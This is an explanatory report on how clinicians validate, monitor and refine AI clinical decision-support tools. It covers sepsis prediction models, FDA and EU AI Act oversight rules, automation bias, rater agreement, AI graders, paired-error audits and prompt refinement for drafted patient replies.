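# How clinicians oversee AI that supports clinical decisions: validation, prompts, calibration, pilots, record integration and error catching

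## What clinicians are asked to oversee

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient at the time of a decision. Much of it is old and simple, such as a warning that two drugs interact or a reminder that a patient is due for breast screening. Hospitals and clinics now also use artificial intelligence (AI) for this. Some of these tools are statistical models that estimate a patient's risk of an illness or complication. Others use a large language model (LLM), an AI model that reads and writes text, to summarise records, comment on treatment or draft letters. Most run inside or alongside the electronic health record (EHR), the system in which clinicians read and write patients' notes, results and orders.

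All of these tools make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is a clinician who checks the output. AHRQ, the US government agency for research on healthcare quality, says this changes the clinician's role from making the decision to reviewing what the AI proposes, as the "final filter". AHRQ also cautions that this depends on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do.

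The difficulty of checking an AI's output depends partly on what its errors look like. For example, a model may use vital signs and laboratory results to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A score of 12% cannot be right or wrong about one patient, because some patients with that score will develop sepsis and most will not. A fault in the model therefore shows only in the figures for hundreds of patients. The most dangerous error, a low score for someone who is already ill, produces no alert for the clinician to question.

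An LLM that comments on a treatment plan makes a different kind of mistake. Suppose a doctor prescribes an antibiotic and the model recommends a lower dose, citing kidney failure, but the kidney result it used is from an admission two years ago. The pharmacology is sound, so the doctor has to open the laboratory results and check the date to find the mistake.

Drafted messages can also leave out something important. Suppose a patient who takes a blood thinner writes to ask whether she should stop it before a tooth extraction, and mentions in passing that her stools have turned black, which may mean internal bleeding. An LLM drafts a courteous, accurate reply about the extraction but does not mention the stools. A busy nurse who reads only the draft will find no mistakes, because noticing the omission requires going back to the patient's message.

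### Approving the tool and checking the case

Clinicians oversee these tools in two ways. In set-up oversight, they help test, adjust, approve and monitor a tool as a whole. In case review, a clinician checks one output for one patient before acting on it. Different people usually do the two jobs, though job titles vary and in a small clinic one doctor may do most of the work described here. The sepsis score is a convenient example to follow from design to daily use.

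The vendor picks the patient records for training, decides what counts as a case of sepsis, builds the model and writes the instructions for use. A careful vendor asks clinicians to debate the definition of sepsis, because it determines what the model learns to predict. At the hospital, a clinical informatician takes over. This specialist in the hospital's information systems, often a doctor or nurse by training, connects the model to the EHR, makes sure that the lactate value the model needs is the one the laboratory reports, and tests the score on the hospital's own past patients. The informatician also works with doctors and nurses from the wards to set the alert threshold, the predicted risk above which the tool notifies someone. A safety committee of senior clinicians and managers then reviews the test results and decides whether the tool may go live, on which wards and under what conditions.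 The committee can also withdraw the tool later.

Case review begins once the tool is live. For example, when a nurse on a night shift gets an alert about a patient, she or the doctor on call examines him, reads his chart and decides whether to take blood cultures and start antibiotics. If the alert was plainly wrong, the nurse's report is one of the few ways the committee will learn of it, provided she has a quick way to send one.

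Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, divide responsibility in a similar way for European hospitals. On their reading, the vendor is mainly responsible for the product's formal assessment, technical documentation and quality management, while the hospital is responsible for safe use on its own wards. They had a panel of clinicians, lawyers and informatics specialists divide the hospital's responsibilities among its IT, legal, clinical and ethics departments.

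A hospital needs both set-up oversight and case review because they rest on different knowledge. The committee may know that three alerts in ten are correct, but not that a particular patient's heart has run fast for years. The nurse knows this about her patient, but she sees too few alerts in a month to tell whether the threshold is too low.

### Counting a tool's errors

The committee's knowledge comes from counts. Before counting, someone has to set a reference standard, which is the agreed correct answer for each patient, such as a diagnosis two specialists reach from the full chart. The figures below are invented and describe 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis.

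| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition for whom the tool alerts, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom it does not alert, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 40 of 135, or about 30%.

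Of these measures, positive predictive value is the one the treating clinician experiences most directly. Even with 90% specificity, seven in ten of the tool's alerts are false because patients without sepsis outnumber patients with it by nineteen to one. Positive predictive value also changes with the ward. If the hospital moves the tool to a unit where only 10 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the tool will give 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, and positive predictive value will drop to about 7%.

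Overall accuracy, the share of all patients whom the tool classifies correctly, is a poor guide here. The tool in the table has an accuracy of 89.5%, but a tool that never alerted would score 95% while missing every case.

LLM output is harder to sort into true and false positives and negatives. A drafted reply can be mostly correct but contain one harmful sentence, or it can cause harm by leaving something out. Clinicians therefore have to agree on what counts as an error, and how serious each kind is, before anyone can count errors.

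### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, distinguishes two forms in its *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance (2026). In an error of commission, the clinician follows incorrect advice, as when a doctor lowers an antibiotic dose on advice based on an old kidney result. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt, as when a nurse sends a reply that doesn't mention a patient's black stools because the software didn't flag them.

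In the table, the 95 false alerts can lead to errors of commission, and the 10 silent misses can lead to errors of omission. Case review works much better for the false alerts because it starts from an output, and a missed case of sepsis produces none. Protection against the misses has to come from a threshold that misses fewer cases, or from staff who keep looking for sepsis as they did before the tool was introduced.

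AHRQ distinguishes automation bias from automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system poorly. Complacency grows when a system is highly reliable, so clinicians who have seen a tool be right for months may stop looking closely and miss the rare failure. Because of confirmation bias, clinicians also tend to check an output less closely when it agrees with what they already suspect. AHRQ also notes that hospitals often bring in AI to lighten clinicians' workload, and that clinicians may get that benefit by reviewing the output less carefully. Researchers ran experiments on how people respond to automated systems long before regulators wrote automation bias into their rules.

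### What the rules require

In the United States, human review helps to decide whether a tool comes under FDA device regulation at all. Congress wrote the test into law in 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act. Decision-support software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from instruments such as an electrocardiogram.
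2. It works from medical information about the patient, or from other medical information such as clinical guidelines and published studies.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on it.

Under the fourth criterion, the law does not require the regulator to check the device if the clinician can check its reasoning.

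FDA's current guidance on these criteria, issued on 29 January 2026, replaces a version from 6 January and is not binding. For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, users and patients, list the inputs and their required quality, and explain in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. That explanation should describe the underlying data in enough detail for clinicians to judge whether the patients in it resemble their own. For each patient, the output should also show what is missing or unexpected in the record.

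One of FDA's examples shows how demanding this is. A tool suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, the decision is not urgent, and the label names the intended users and patients. FDA still classes it as a device because the clinician cannot see which parts of the record the software used, how the training and validation data break down by site, breast density or ethnicity, or which variables drove the recommendation.

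FDA also holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. A sepsis alert is therefore a device. FDA may choose not to enforce device requirements for a score that predicts future cardiovascular events from inputs such as smoking status and blood pressure, but this does not apply if the score covers the next 24 hours. The law firm Covington pointed out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

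LLM tools are harder to classify. FDA says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that proposes a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, so long as a professional reviews, revises and finalises the plan and the software does not analyse brain scans. An LLM that uses the text of the chart to comment on plans might get similar treatment if its developer can explain usefully where the comments come from, which is hard for a model whose answers do not trace back to a particular guideline or study. The drafted message is even harder to classify because a clinician reads it first, but its advice is for the patient, and FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device.

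The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires clinicians to check AI that it classes as high-risk, and it does not exempt a tool because a clinician can check it. Dennstädt and colleagues expect most clinical AI to fall into that class. The Act divides the duty between the provider, usually the vendor, and the deployer, here the hospital.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, consolidated to 27 July 2026, the provider must design the system so that the people who oversee it in the hospital can understand its capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

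The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires the hospital, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also follow the instructions for use, monitor how the system performs, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health or safety, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities. The support requirement could matter because a nurse with training and authority but no spare time cannot review much.

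Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A hospital controls much of that context, including staffing, workload and the number of alerts per shift. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Automation* that the human reviewer needs real competence and independence of judgement, not just a formal presence.

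Neither article applies yet. In June 2026, Dennstädt and colleagues gave August 2026 as the deadline, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it in July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, listed in Annex I. The law firm Cooley, in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, puts medical devices under the later date. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

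Even the 2028 date may not hold for medical devices. The Commission has proposed moving them to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I as part of a revision of device law. When the EU moved machinery there in July, most of the high-risk rules stopped applying directly to it. The German Medical Association (2026) wants lawmakers to drop the proposal or write the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 26, into device law. The European Parliament is due to vote on the revision in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

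In its 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models, the World Health Organization advises developers to involve health workers and patients from the early stages of design. It also warns that automation bias can lead clinicians to overlook errors they would otherwise catch.

These rules and recommendations cover who should be able to check the AI and with what information, but none of them sets how many errors the checks must catch. A hospital that relies on its clinicians for these checks therefore has to find out whether they do each task well, from testing the model to reading the draft before it goes to the patient. It also has to find out whether their work raises the catch rate, the share of wrong or harmful outputs that clinicians reject or correct, enough to keep patients safe.

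## Validating a model against clinicians' judgement

Before a hospital starts using a tool, clinicians need to score its output on the hospital's own patients. A vendor's published accuracy can't replace this check, as hospitals learned from a widely used sepsis score.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a large US supplier of EHR software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. They found an AUROC of 0.63, well below Epic's own figure. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than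 a random patient without it. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.0. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that, at an alert threshold of 6, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct.

Part of the gap came from the reference standard. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a high score at that point gives her little new information.

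Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses because it would reduce false alerts, Healthcare IT News reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But a higher threshold would also have caught fewer cases, and it would not have changed the model's AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

Tests elsewhere gave very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83, from slightly worse than chance to fairly good. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A hospital would have had to test the model itself to know where in that range it fell.

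Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Hospitals can fine-tune it by training it further on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had all fine-tuned it. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites.

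The new version still needs local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more cases. Even at locally chosen thresholds, only 13% to 26% of alerts were correct. These figures leave out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because the model has no reliable score for them. Such patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

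Epic told Wong and colleagues in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still used version 1, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using version 2.

Dutta and colleagues showed that a sepsis model's AUROC can vary with the definition of sepsis used as the reference standard. They ran version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, with the scores hidden from clinicians, and compared the scores with three official definitions. The AUROC was 0.89 under the definition common in research (5,832 cases), 0.94 under the one for US hospital quality reporting (2,366 cases), and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance (3,881 cases). A committee that sees only "AUROC 0.94" in a sales document should ask which patients counted as having sepsis.

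### Choosing cases and writing the rubric

To validate a sepsis score, a computer can apply the definition of sepsis to thousands of records, and clinicians check a sample. Dutta and colleagues, for example, reviewed 35 randomly chosen charts. Validating an LLM that comments on treatment plans takes far more of clinicians' time because someone has to read and judge each comment.

The cases should come from the wards where the tool will run, selected consecutively or at random. If the team picks cases because they are interesting, the results may not show how the tool performs on typical ones. The records should keep their gaps, duplicates and out-of-date results, since records in routine use will have them too. The team may need to add cases of rare but dangerous situations, such as pregnancy or dialysis, and should report these separately so they don't distort the overall error rate.

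The clinicians then write a rubric, the scoring rules that every rater will follow. It should cover omissions as well as false statements, and grade errors by how much they could harm the patient. A simple scale for treatment-plan comments might look like this.

| Grade | Possible consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No error | The comment is correct and complete |
| 1 | No effect on care | Wrong year for an old operation |
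| 2 | Unnecessary test or short delay | Request to repeat last week's scan |
| 3 | Temporary harm | Antibiotic dose too low because of an old kidney result |
| 4 | Lasting harm or death | No mention of a recorded penicillin allergy when the plan includes amoxicillin |

The team should report the number of errors at each severity grade, because a rating of "96% acceptable" on 100 outputs could mean four misspelt drug names or four missed allergies.

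A generous rubric can make a model look better than it is. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, only about the first 40 words of difficult published cases. The model solved 42% of the cases when the right diagnosis could appear anywhere in a list of ten, but only 12% when it had to come first. Forty words rarely contain enough information to make a diagnosis, so much of that 42% probably reflects good guessing.

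At least two clinicians should then label every case without seeing each other's answers or knowing which system wrote the output. They can settle disagreements through discussion, or a third clinician can decide. The team should keep the original labels because it needs them to measure agreement.

Before scoring, the team locks the model version, its instructions and any documents it can look up. If someone improves the tool after seeing the results, the next test needs new cases because the old ones informed the changes.

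Published guidance gives hospitals limited help with validating a model against clinicians' judgement. Evans, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation*, reviewed 32 frameworks for building or testing clinical decision support tools. Nine made no recommendations about clinicians' involvement. None of the reporting guidelines, which set out what a published study should describe, required expert clinical input.

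### Measuring agreement between clinicians

Suppose two doctors each read the same 100 LLM comments and mark them as harmful or acceptable.

| | Doctor B: harmful | Doctor B: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: harmful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Doctor A: acceptable | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 comments, which sounds good. But both doctors call most comments acceptable, so they would often agree even if they marked them at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. By chance, both would say "harmful" for 10% × 10% = 1% of comments and "acceptable" for 90% × 90% = 81%, which makes 82% expected agreement. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

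kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On a common scale, 0.44 counts as "moderate", which seems generous here because the two doctors each thought ten comments were harmful but had only five in common.

For severity grades, weighted kappa is more useful than unweighted kappa because it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In the usual quadratic version, a gap of three grades counts nine times as much as a gap of one. Kappa tends to fall when one category is rare, even if raters agree on nearly every case, so the table of raw counts should appear beside it.

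Low agreement means that the reference standard is unreliable, and so is any score based on it. From the table above, the hospital could report that 5% of comments are harmful (if both doctors must say so), 10% (using either doctor's ratings alone) or 15% (if at least one doctor must say so), and which figure it uses could determine whether the tool goes live.

The remedy depends on why the doctors disagree. If Doctor A counted interactions with drugs the patient had already stopped and Doctor B did not, the rubric was vague, and they can clarify it and label a fresh batch. If they disagree about whether an elderly patient should take a blood thinner at all, there may be no single right answer. The team could then revise the rubric to accept a range of answers, or report contested cases separately.

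Some disagreement will remain. In the five sets of cases that Buckley and colleagues used, physicians agreed with each other on 67% to 95% of scores. Requiring a model to agree with one doctor 90% of the time makes little sense on a task where two doctors agree 67% of the time.

### Whether clinicians' ratings can be trusted

Two raters can also agree and both be wrong. They might favour an answer because they like the tool or because the answer is well written. Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) looked for these effects at Soroka University Medical Center in Israel in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*.

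Five physicians took part. In the first stage, each brought five real clinical dilemmas, put them to three LLM tools and rated the answers, knowing which tool had written each one. That gave 75 ratings. In the second stage, each brought five new dilemmas and received four answers to each: three from the same LLM tools, operated by researchers, and one that a researcher had written without AI. All four had the same layout, length and style, and the physicians did not know the source of each answer.

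The median rating for LLM answers was 4.0 out of 5 in both stages (p = 0.90), so the physicians showed no sign of favouring the LLMs when they knew the source. When blinded, they rated the human answers somewhat higher for reliability, clarity and new information, but the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

The dilemmas and the person asking the questions changed between stages along with the blinding, which weakens the comparison. The researchers calculated that a study of this size could miss a difference of less than about half a point.

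More worryingly, the physicians' satisfaction was at most weakly linked to the quality of the citations, which independent researchers judged by checking whether the cited papers existed and were relevant. About 65% of the citations from OpenAI's o1 model did not exist, but this did not noticeably lower its ratings. OpenEvidence, a tool built for healthcare, invented no citations but was not rated higher for it.

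The study did not measure whether the clinical advice was correct, and an answer with a false citation can still be right. But the results suggest that asking raters how good an answer is is a poor way to validate a model. Hospitals should require raters to open the chart or the guideline and mark specific errors. They can also test their raters by including a few answers with known mistakes and counting how many of those mistakes the raters find.

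### Using an AI to grade the AI

Careful rating is slow, so many teams have a second LLM do the grading. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, found 134 studies that did this and warn that AI graders may prefer longer answers, the first answer in a pair, fluent but weak reasoning, or output from related models. Shuffling the answers, hiding their source and controlling their length reduce these biases.

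A model's agreement with physicians can vary widely by task, so a good result on one task doesn't predict the result on another. Buckley and colleagues tested three commercial models that newer versions have since replaced. On one set of diagnostic cases with a detailed 19-point rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the physicians on 68% of answers, about as often as physicians agreed with each other. The figure was 30% for GPT-5 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.6. But on real emergency cases, Claude reached 91%, slightly above the physicians' 88%.

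The researchers then fine-tuned a smaller open model on 2 to 46 physician-scored cases per task. On three of the five tasks, the model agreed with the physicians at least as well as they agreed with each other. It is small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, so patient data need not leave the hospital.

Using several AI graders is not necessarily safer than using one. If they all miss the same errors, adding more graders only makes the wrong answer look more certain. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians and four LLM graders judged 50 answers, and all four LLMs were more lenient than the stricter clinician. But in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of LLMs came closer to the original expert panels' scores than a second human panel did, although that human panel scored only 30 cases.

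*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends keeping physicians as the main reference and checking an AI grader against them separately on each criterion. A grader that reliably spots missing facts may be poor at judging whether a treatment is safe. Clinicians could label a few hundred outputs, compare the grader's scores with their own on each criterion, and use it only for the criteria on which it does well. They should still read everything it marks as dangerous and a sample of what it passes.

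### Testing again after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning produces a different model, so earlier test results no longer apply. The new test must use patients who were not in the training data. If the data are split by document instead of by patient, a patient's March admission can end up in the training set and her June admission in the test set, and the model may do well because it has already seen her history. Dutta and colleagues trained on encounters from early 2023 and tested on patients from 2024, with no overlap between the two groups.

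Clinicians also need to check whether training a model on a narrow task has damaged skills it already had, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. For instance, an LLM fine-tuned to write discharge letters in the hospital's style might become less likely to mention a drug allergy. The simplest check is to run the old and new versions on the same cases. If the new version fixes twelve errors and introduces five, the average improves, but clinicians should still review the five new errors.

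Average agreement can mislead, as the grader from Buckley and colleagues shows. On the emergency cases, fine-tuning raised the grader's agreement with physicians, but its kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained it without balancing common and rare scores. Accuracy hardly changed, but weighted kappa was 0.51, compared with 0.72 with balanced training, because the model had drifted towards the most common scores.

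The published evidence on adapted models is limited. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models* (Patel, Khand and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of fine-tuning, retrieval (looking up documents and passing them to the LLM) and combinations of the two. Twenty-two were benchmark tests. Only four were prospective, meaning they followed new cases as they arrived, and all four were small proof-of-concept studies. Only a minority included external validation, which tests the model on data from a different source than its development data. The reviewers judged 25 studies to be at high risk of bias and just one at low risk. Common faults included missing external validation and no check of calibration, which is whether stated probabilities match how often events occur.

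When researchers did test a model on outside groups of patients, its performance sometimes fell sharply. One system for distinguishing stroke from other conditions was right in 99.0% of cases at its original site, 95.5% in one outside group and 79.1% in another.

Retrieval needs the same scrutiny. Giving an LLM the European guideline on acute coronary syndrome raised its accuracy on related questions from 71.1% to 92.1%. But in a German emergency department, retrieval introduced formal errors into 23% of responses, and physicians found the version without retrieval more useful.

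### Checking whether clinicians and the model make the same mistakes

A model can pass all these tests and still fail on the same patients as the doctors, in which case neither will catch the other's errors. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose a paired-error audit to measure this overlap before launch.

For each case, a clinician first records a diagnosis and plan without AI. The locked model then works from the same information, without the clinician's answer. The evaluators score both against a reference standard agreed in advance. Amoei and colleagues give an invented example with 1,000 cases:

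| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 84.5% | 6.0% | 90.5% |
| Clinician wrong | 8.0% | 1.5% | 9.5% |
| Total | 92.5% | 7.5% | 100% |

The 8.0% are errors the model might help clinicians correct, and the 6.0% are new errors it might introduce if clinicians defer to it. The 1.5%, where both are wrong, is the double-fault rate.

If the model's errors were independent of the clinicians' errors, both the model and the clinicians would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71% of cases. The observed rate is 2.1 times that. The model is wrong in 7.5% of all cases but in 16% of the cases clinicians get wrong, which is where the hospital most needs it to be right.

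A model and clinicians will probably make some of the same errors because some patients are hard for everyone to assess. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 software experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In mammography, cancers that radiologists find difficult also tend to be difficult for AI.

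The hospital sets its limit before the audit. The paper suggests, as an example, rejecting a model whose double-fault rate is more than 1.2 times the rate expected from independent errors, which here means above 0.86%. The audit found only 15 shared errors in 1,000 cases, so chance could have noticeably affected the rate. The 95% confidence interval, a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.9% to 2.5%. The whole interval is above the limit, so the model narrowly fails. With 14 shared errors, the interval would have started at 0.84%, below the limit, and the audit would have been inconclusive.

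Passing is much harder because the whole interval has to lie below 0.86%. In 1,000 cases, that allows at most two shared errors, but independent errors would produce about seven. A clinician and model with independent errors would pass only 3% of such audits, and most of the rest would be inconclusive. With 20,000 cases, they would pass 60% of the time. If two clinicians each spent ten minutes on a case, 1,000 cases would take about 330 hours and 20,000 would take about 6,700. Few hospitals could spare that much clinician time, so many would have to limit the tool to a narrower group of patients, which Amoei and colleagues allow when an audit is inconclusive.

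The 1.2 limit also needs care because it measures overlap, not harm. A model that was wrong in 20% of cases, independently of the clinicians, would have a double-fault rate of 1.9%. That is worse than the 1.5% of the rejected model in the example, yet with enough cases this model would pass. The rejected model was right in 80 of the 95 cases that clinicians got wrong. Amoei and colleagues partly address this by also requiring the model to be accurate enough and by setting a separate, stricter limit for cases that could cause serious harm. That second limit may be more useful for many hospitals, but it also needs many cases. If serious harm is possible in about 1% of cases, a sample of 1,000 will contain only about ten.

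The audit measures how clinicians and the model perform separately. Once clinicians can see the model's answer, they may drop a correct diagnosis or ignore good advice, so Amoei and colleagues want the hospital to repeat the audit with clinicians using the tool. They know of no hospital that has published even the first audit on its own cases, so a committee has no typical double-fault rate to compare its result with.

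## Refining prompts with clinicians

When testing reveals errors in an LLM tool, the prompt is usually the easiest thing to change. A prompt is the written instructions and patient context that the model receives each time it runs. Clinicians can read it and suggest changes in plain English, and the model doesn't need to be retrained. But each new sentence can affect every output, including those that were already right.

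### What goes into a prompt

*Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) advises clinicians to decide on the task, the reader and the output format first, then add the relevant patient details and name the guideline to follow. A prompt for drafting replies to patients might have these parts.

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Role | You draft replies for a primary care nurse, who will edit them |
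| Task | Answer every question in the patient's message |
| Patient data | Age, allergies, current medicines, dated test results, plan from the last visit |
| Local guidelines | Repeat prescriptions take two working days |
| Output format | Under 120 words, with no abbreviations |
| Missing information | If the record lacks something you need, tell the nurse what is missing and do not guess |

The last part is easy to forget. Without it, a model may fill a gap in the record with a plausible guess.

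Instructions in a prompt can also conflict. In *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI*, Kaur, Budko and colleagues (2025) published a prompt with instructions to ask follow-up questions when information is missing and to keep replies preferably under 150 characters. That limit is about 25 words, which leaves little room for a question.

The hospital may control only some of this. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes Epic's tool at a large Dutch hospital. One model sorts each message into one of four categories that Epic chose: general, results, medications or paperwork. Each category has its own prompt, which a second model uses to draft the reply. If the first model files a message about a blood thinner and black stools under "medications", a bleeding warning in the "general" prompt will have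 no effect.

### The refinement cycle

1. Clinicians review a batch of drafts beside the patient's message and chart, using the rubric from validation.
2. They sort the errors by cause: missing data, a wrong instruction or a limit of the model.
3. The team changes one thing.
4. It reruns the whole test set, including the cases that were already right. Software engineers call this regression testing.
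5. It records the exact prompt, the model version, the data supplied, the reason for the change and the results.

Sorting problems by cause keeps the team from rewording a prompt that did not cause the problem. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from UCHealth in Colorado. A patient reported a thin, yellowish discharge from one nostril, and the draft reply raised the possibility of a brain fluid leak. That might have suited a neurosurgery clinic, but the model had no information about which specialty it was writing for, so the remedy is to supply it.

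Other errors are harder to trace to the prompt. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025) reports that a patient at Ohio State University asked about donating a kidney and the draft gave information about donating blood. Missing chart data would not explain this error.

Clinicians' edits to live drafts are another source of test cases. For *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues collected 146,681 patient messages from Stanford Health Care, each with the AI draft and the clinician's final reply. Comparing the two shows what clinicians changed but not which errors they missed.

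If the team changes two things at once, it cannot tell which one helped. Chance can also mislead the team, because an LLM may answer the same prompt differently each time. *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* (Afshar, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic had fixed the model's temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at 1, and that UW Health in Wisconsin could not change it. Suppose a draft omits an important question 30% of the time. Even if a new prompt makes no difference, a single rerun will include the question 70% of the time, and three reruns will all include it 34% of the time. The team therefore needs to rerun important cases many times under both the old and the new prompt.

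### A worked example

A patient writes that her calf has been sore and swollen since a long flight, and asks whether she can go to her exercise class. The AI's draft reply recommends rest and gentle stretching. It does not ask about chest pain or shortness of breath, which could mean a clot has travelled from her leg to her lungs.

The original instruction was "Answer the patient's question in a friendly tone, in under 120 words." The draft followed it, so the clinicians conclude that the instruction is at fault. In version 2, they add "First ask about any symptom that could mean the patient needs care today." They then run the new prompt on all 200 messages in the test set, 40 of which need a question about urgent symptoms. All counts here are invented.

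| Error | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent question missing (40 messages need one) | 14 | 3 | 4 |
| Needless urgent question (160 messages need none) | 0 | 22 | 5 |
| Total | 14 | 25 | 9 |

Version 2 prevents 11 omissions but introduces needless questions, such as asking a patient who wants a copy of her vaccination record about chest pain. The total number of errors rises from 14 to 25, but the team might prefer version 2 because the omissions are far more dangerous. However, needless questions worry patients, give staff more messages to read, and may lead nurses to skim past the question when it matters.

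For version 3, the team limits the instruction to messages that mention a new or worsening symptom. This removes most of the needless questions but causes one more omission.

The team then runs version 3 on 100 messages that nobody looked at while writing the prompt. Twenty of these messages need an urgent question, and the drafts for 4 of them (20%) omit it, twice the rate in the original test set. The clinicians wrote the instruction with the first 200 messages in mind, so it may fit those messages better than new ones. The difference could also be chance, since with only 20 relevant messages the 95% confidence interval for the omission rate is about 8% to 42%.

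Similar trade-offs may occur in real tools. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024) suggests that guardrails against overconfident medical advice may explain why physicians found AI drafts unhelpful more often than staff replies.

### What happened in live and pilot tools

The most favourable results come from Sutter Health in California. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that five physicians and five patient advisers helped to refine a prompt there using 116 messages, then checked it on another 200 and on 761 drafts in live use. Physicians accepted significantly more drafts after the revisions and rated 74% as helpful. Yan, Knapp and Leong, who ran the project, concluded that changing the prompt alone can be effective. But accepted drafts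 included those that physicians chose to edit, so the acceptance rate does not show how many contained a serious error.

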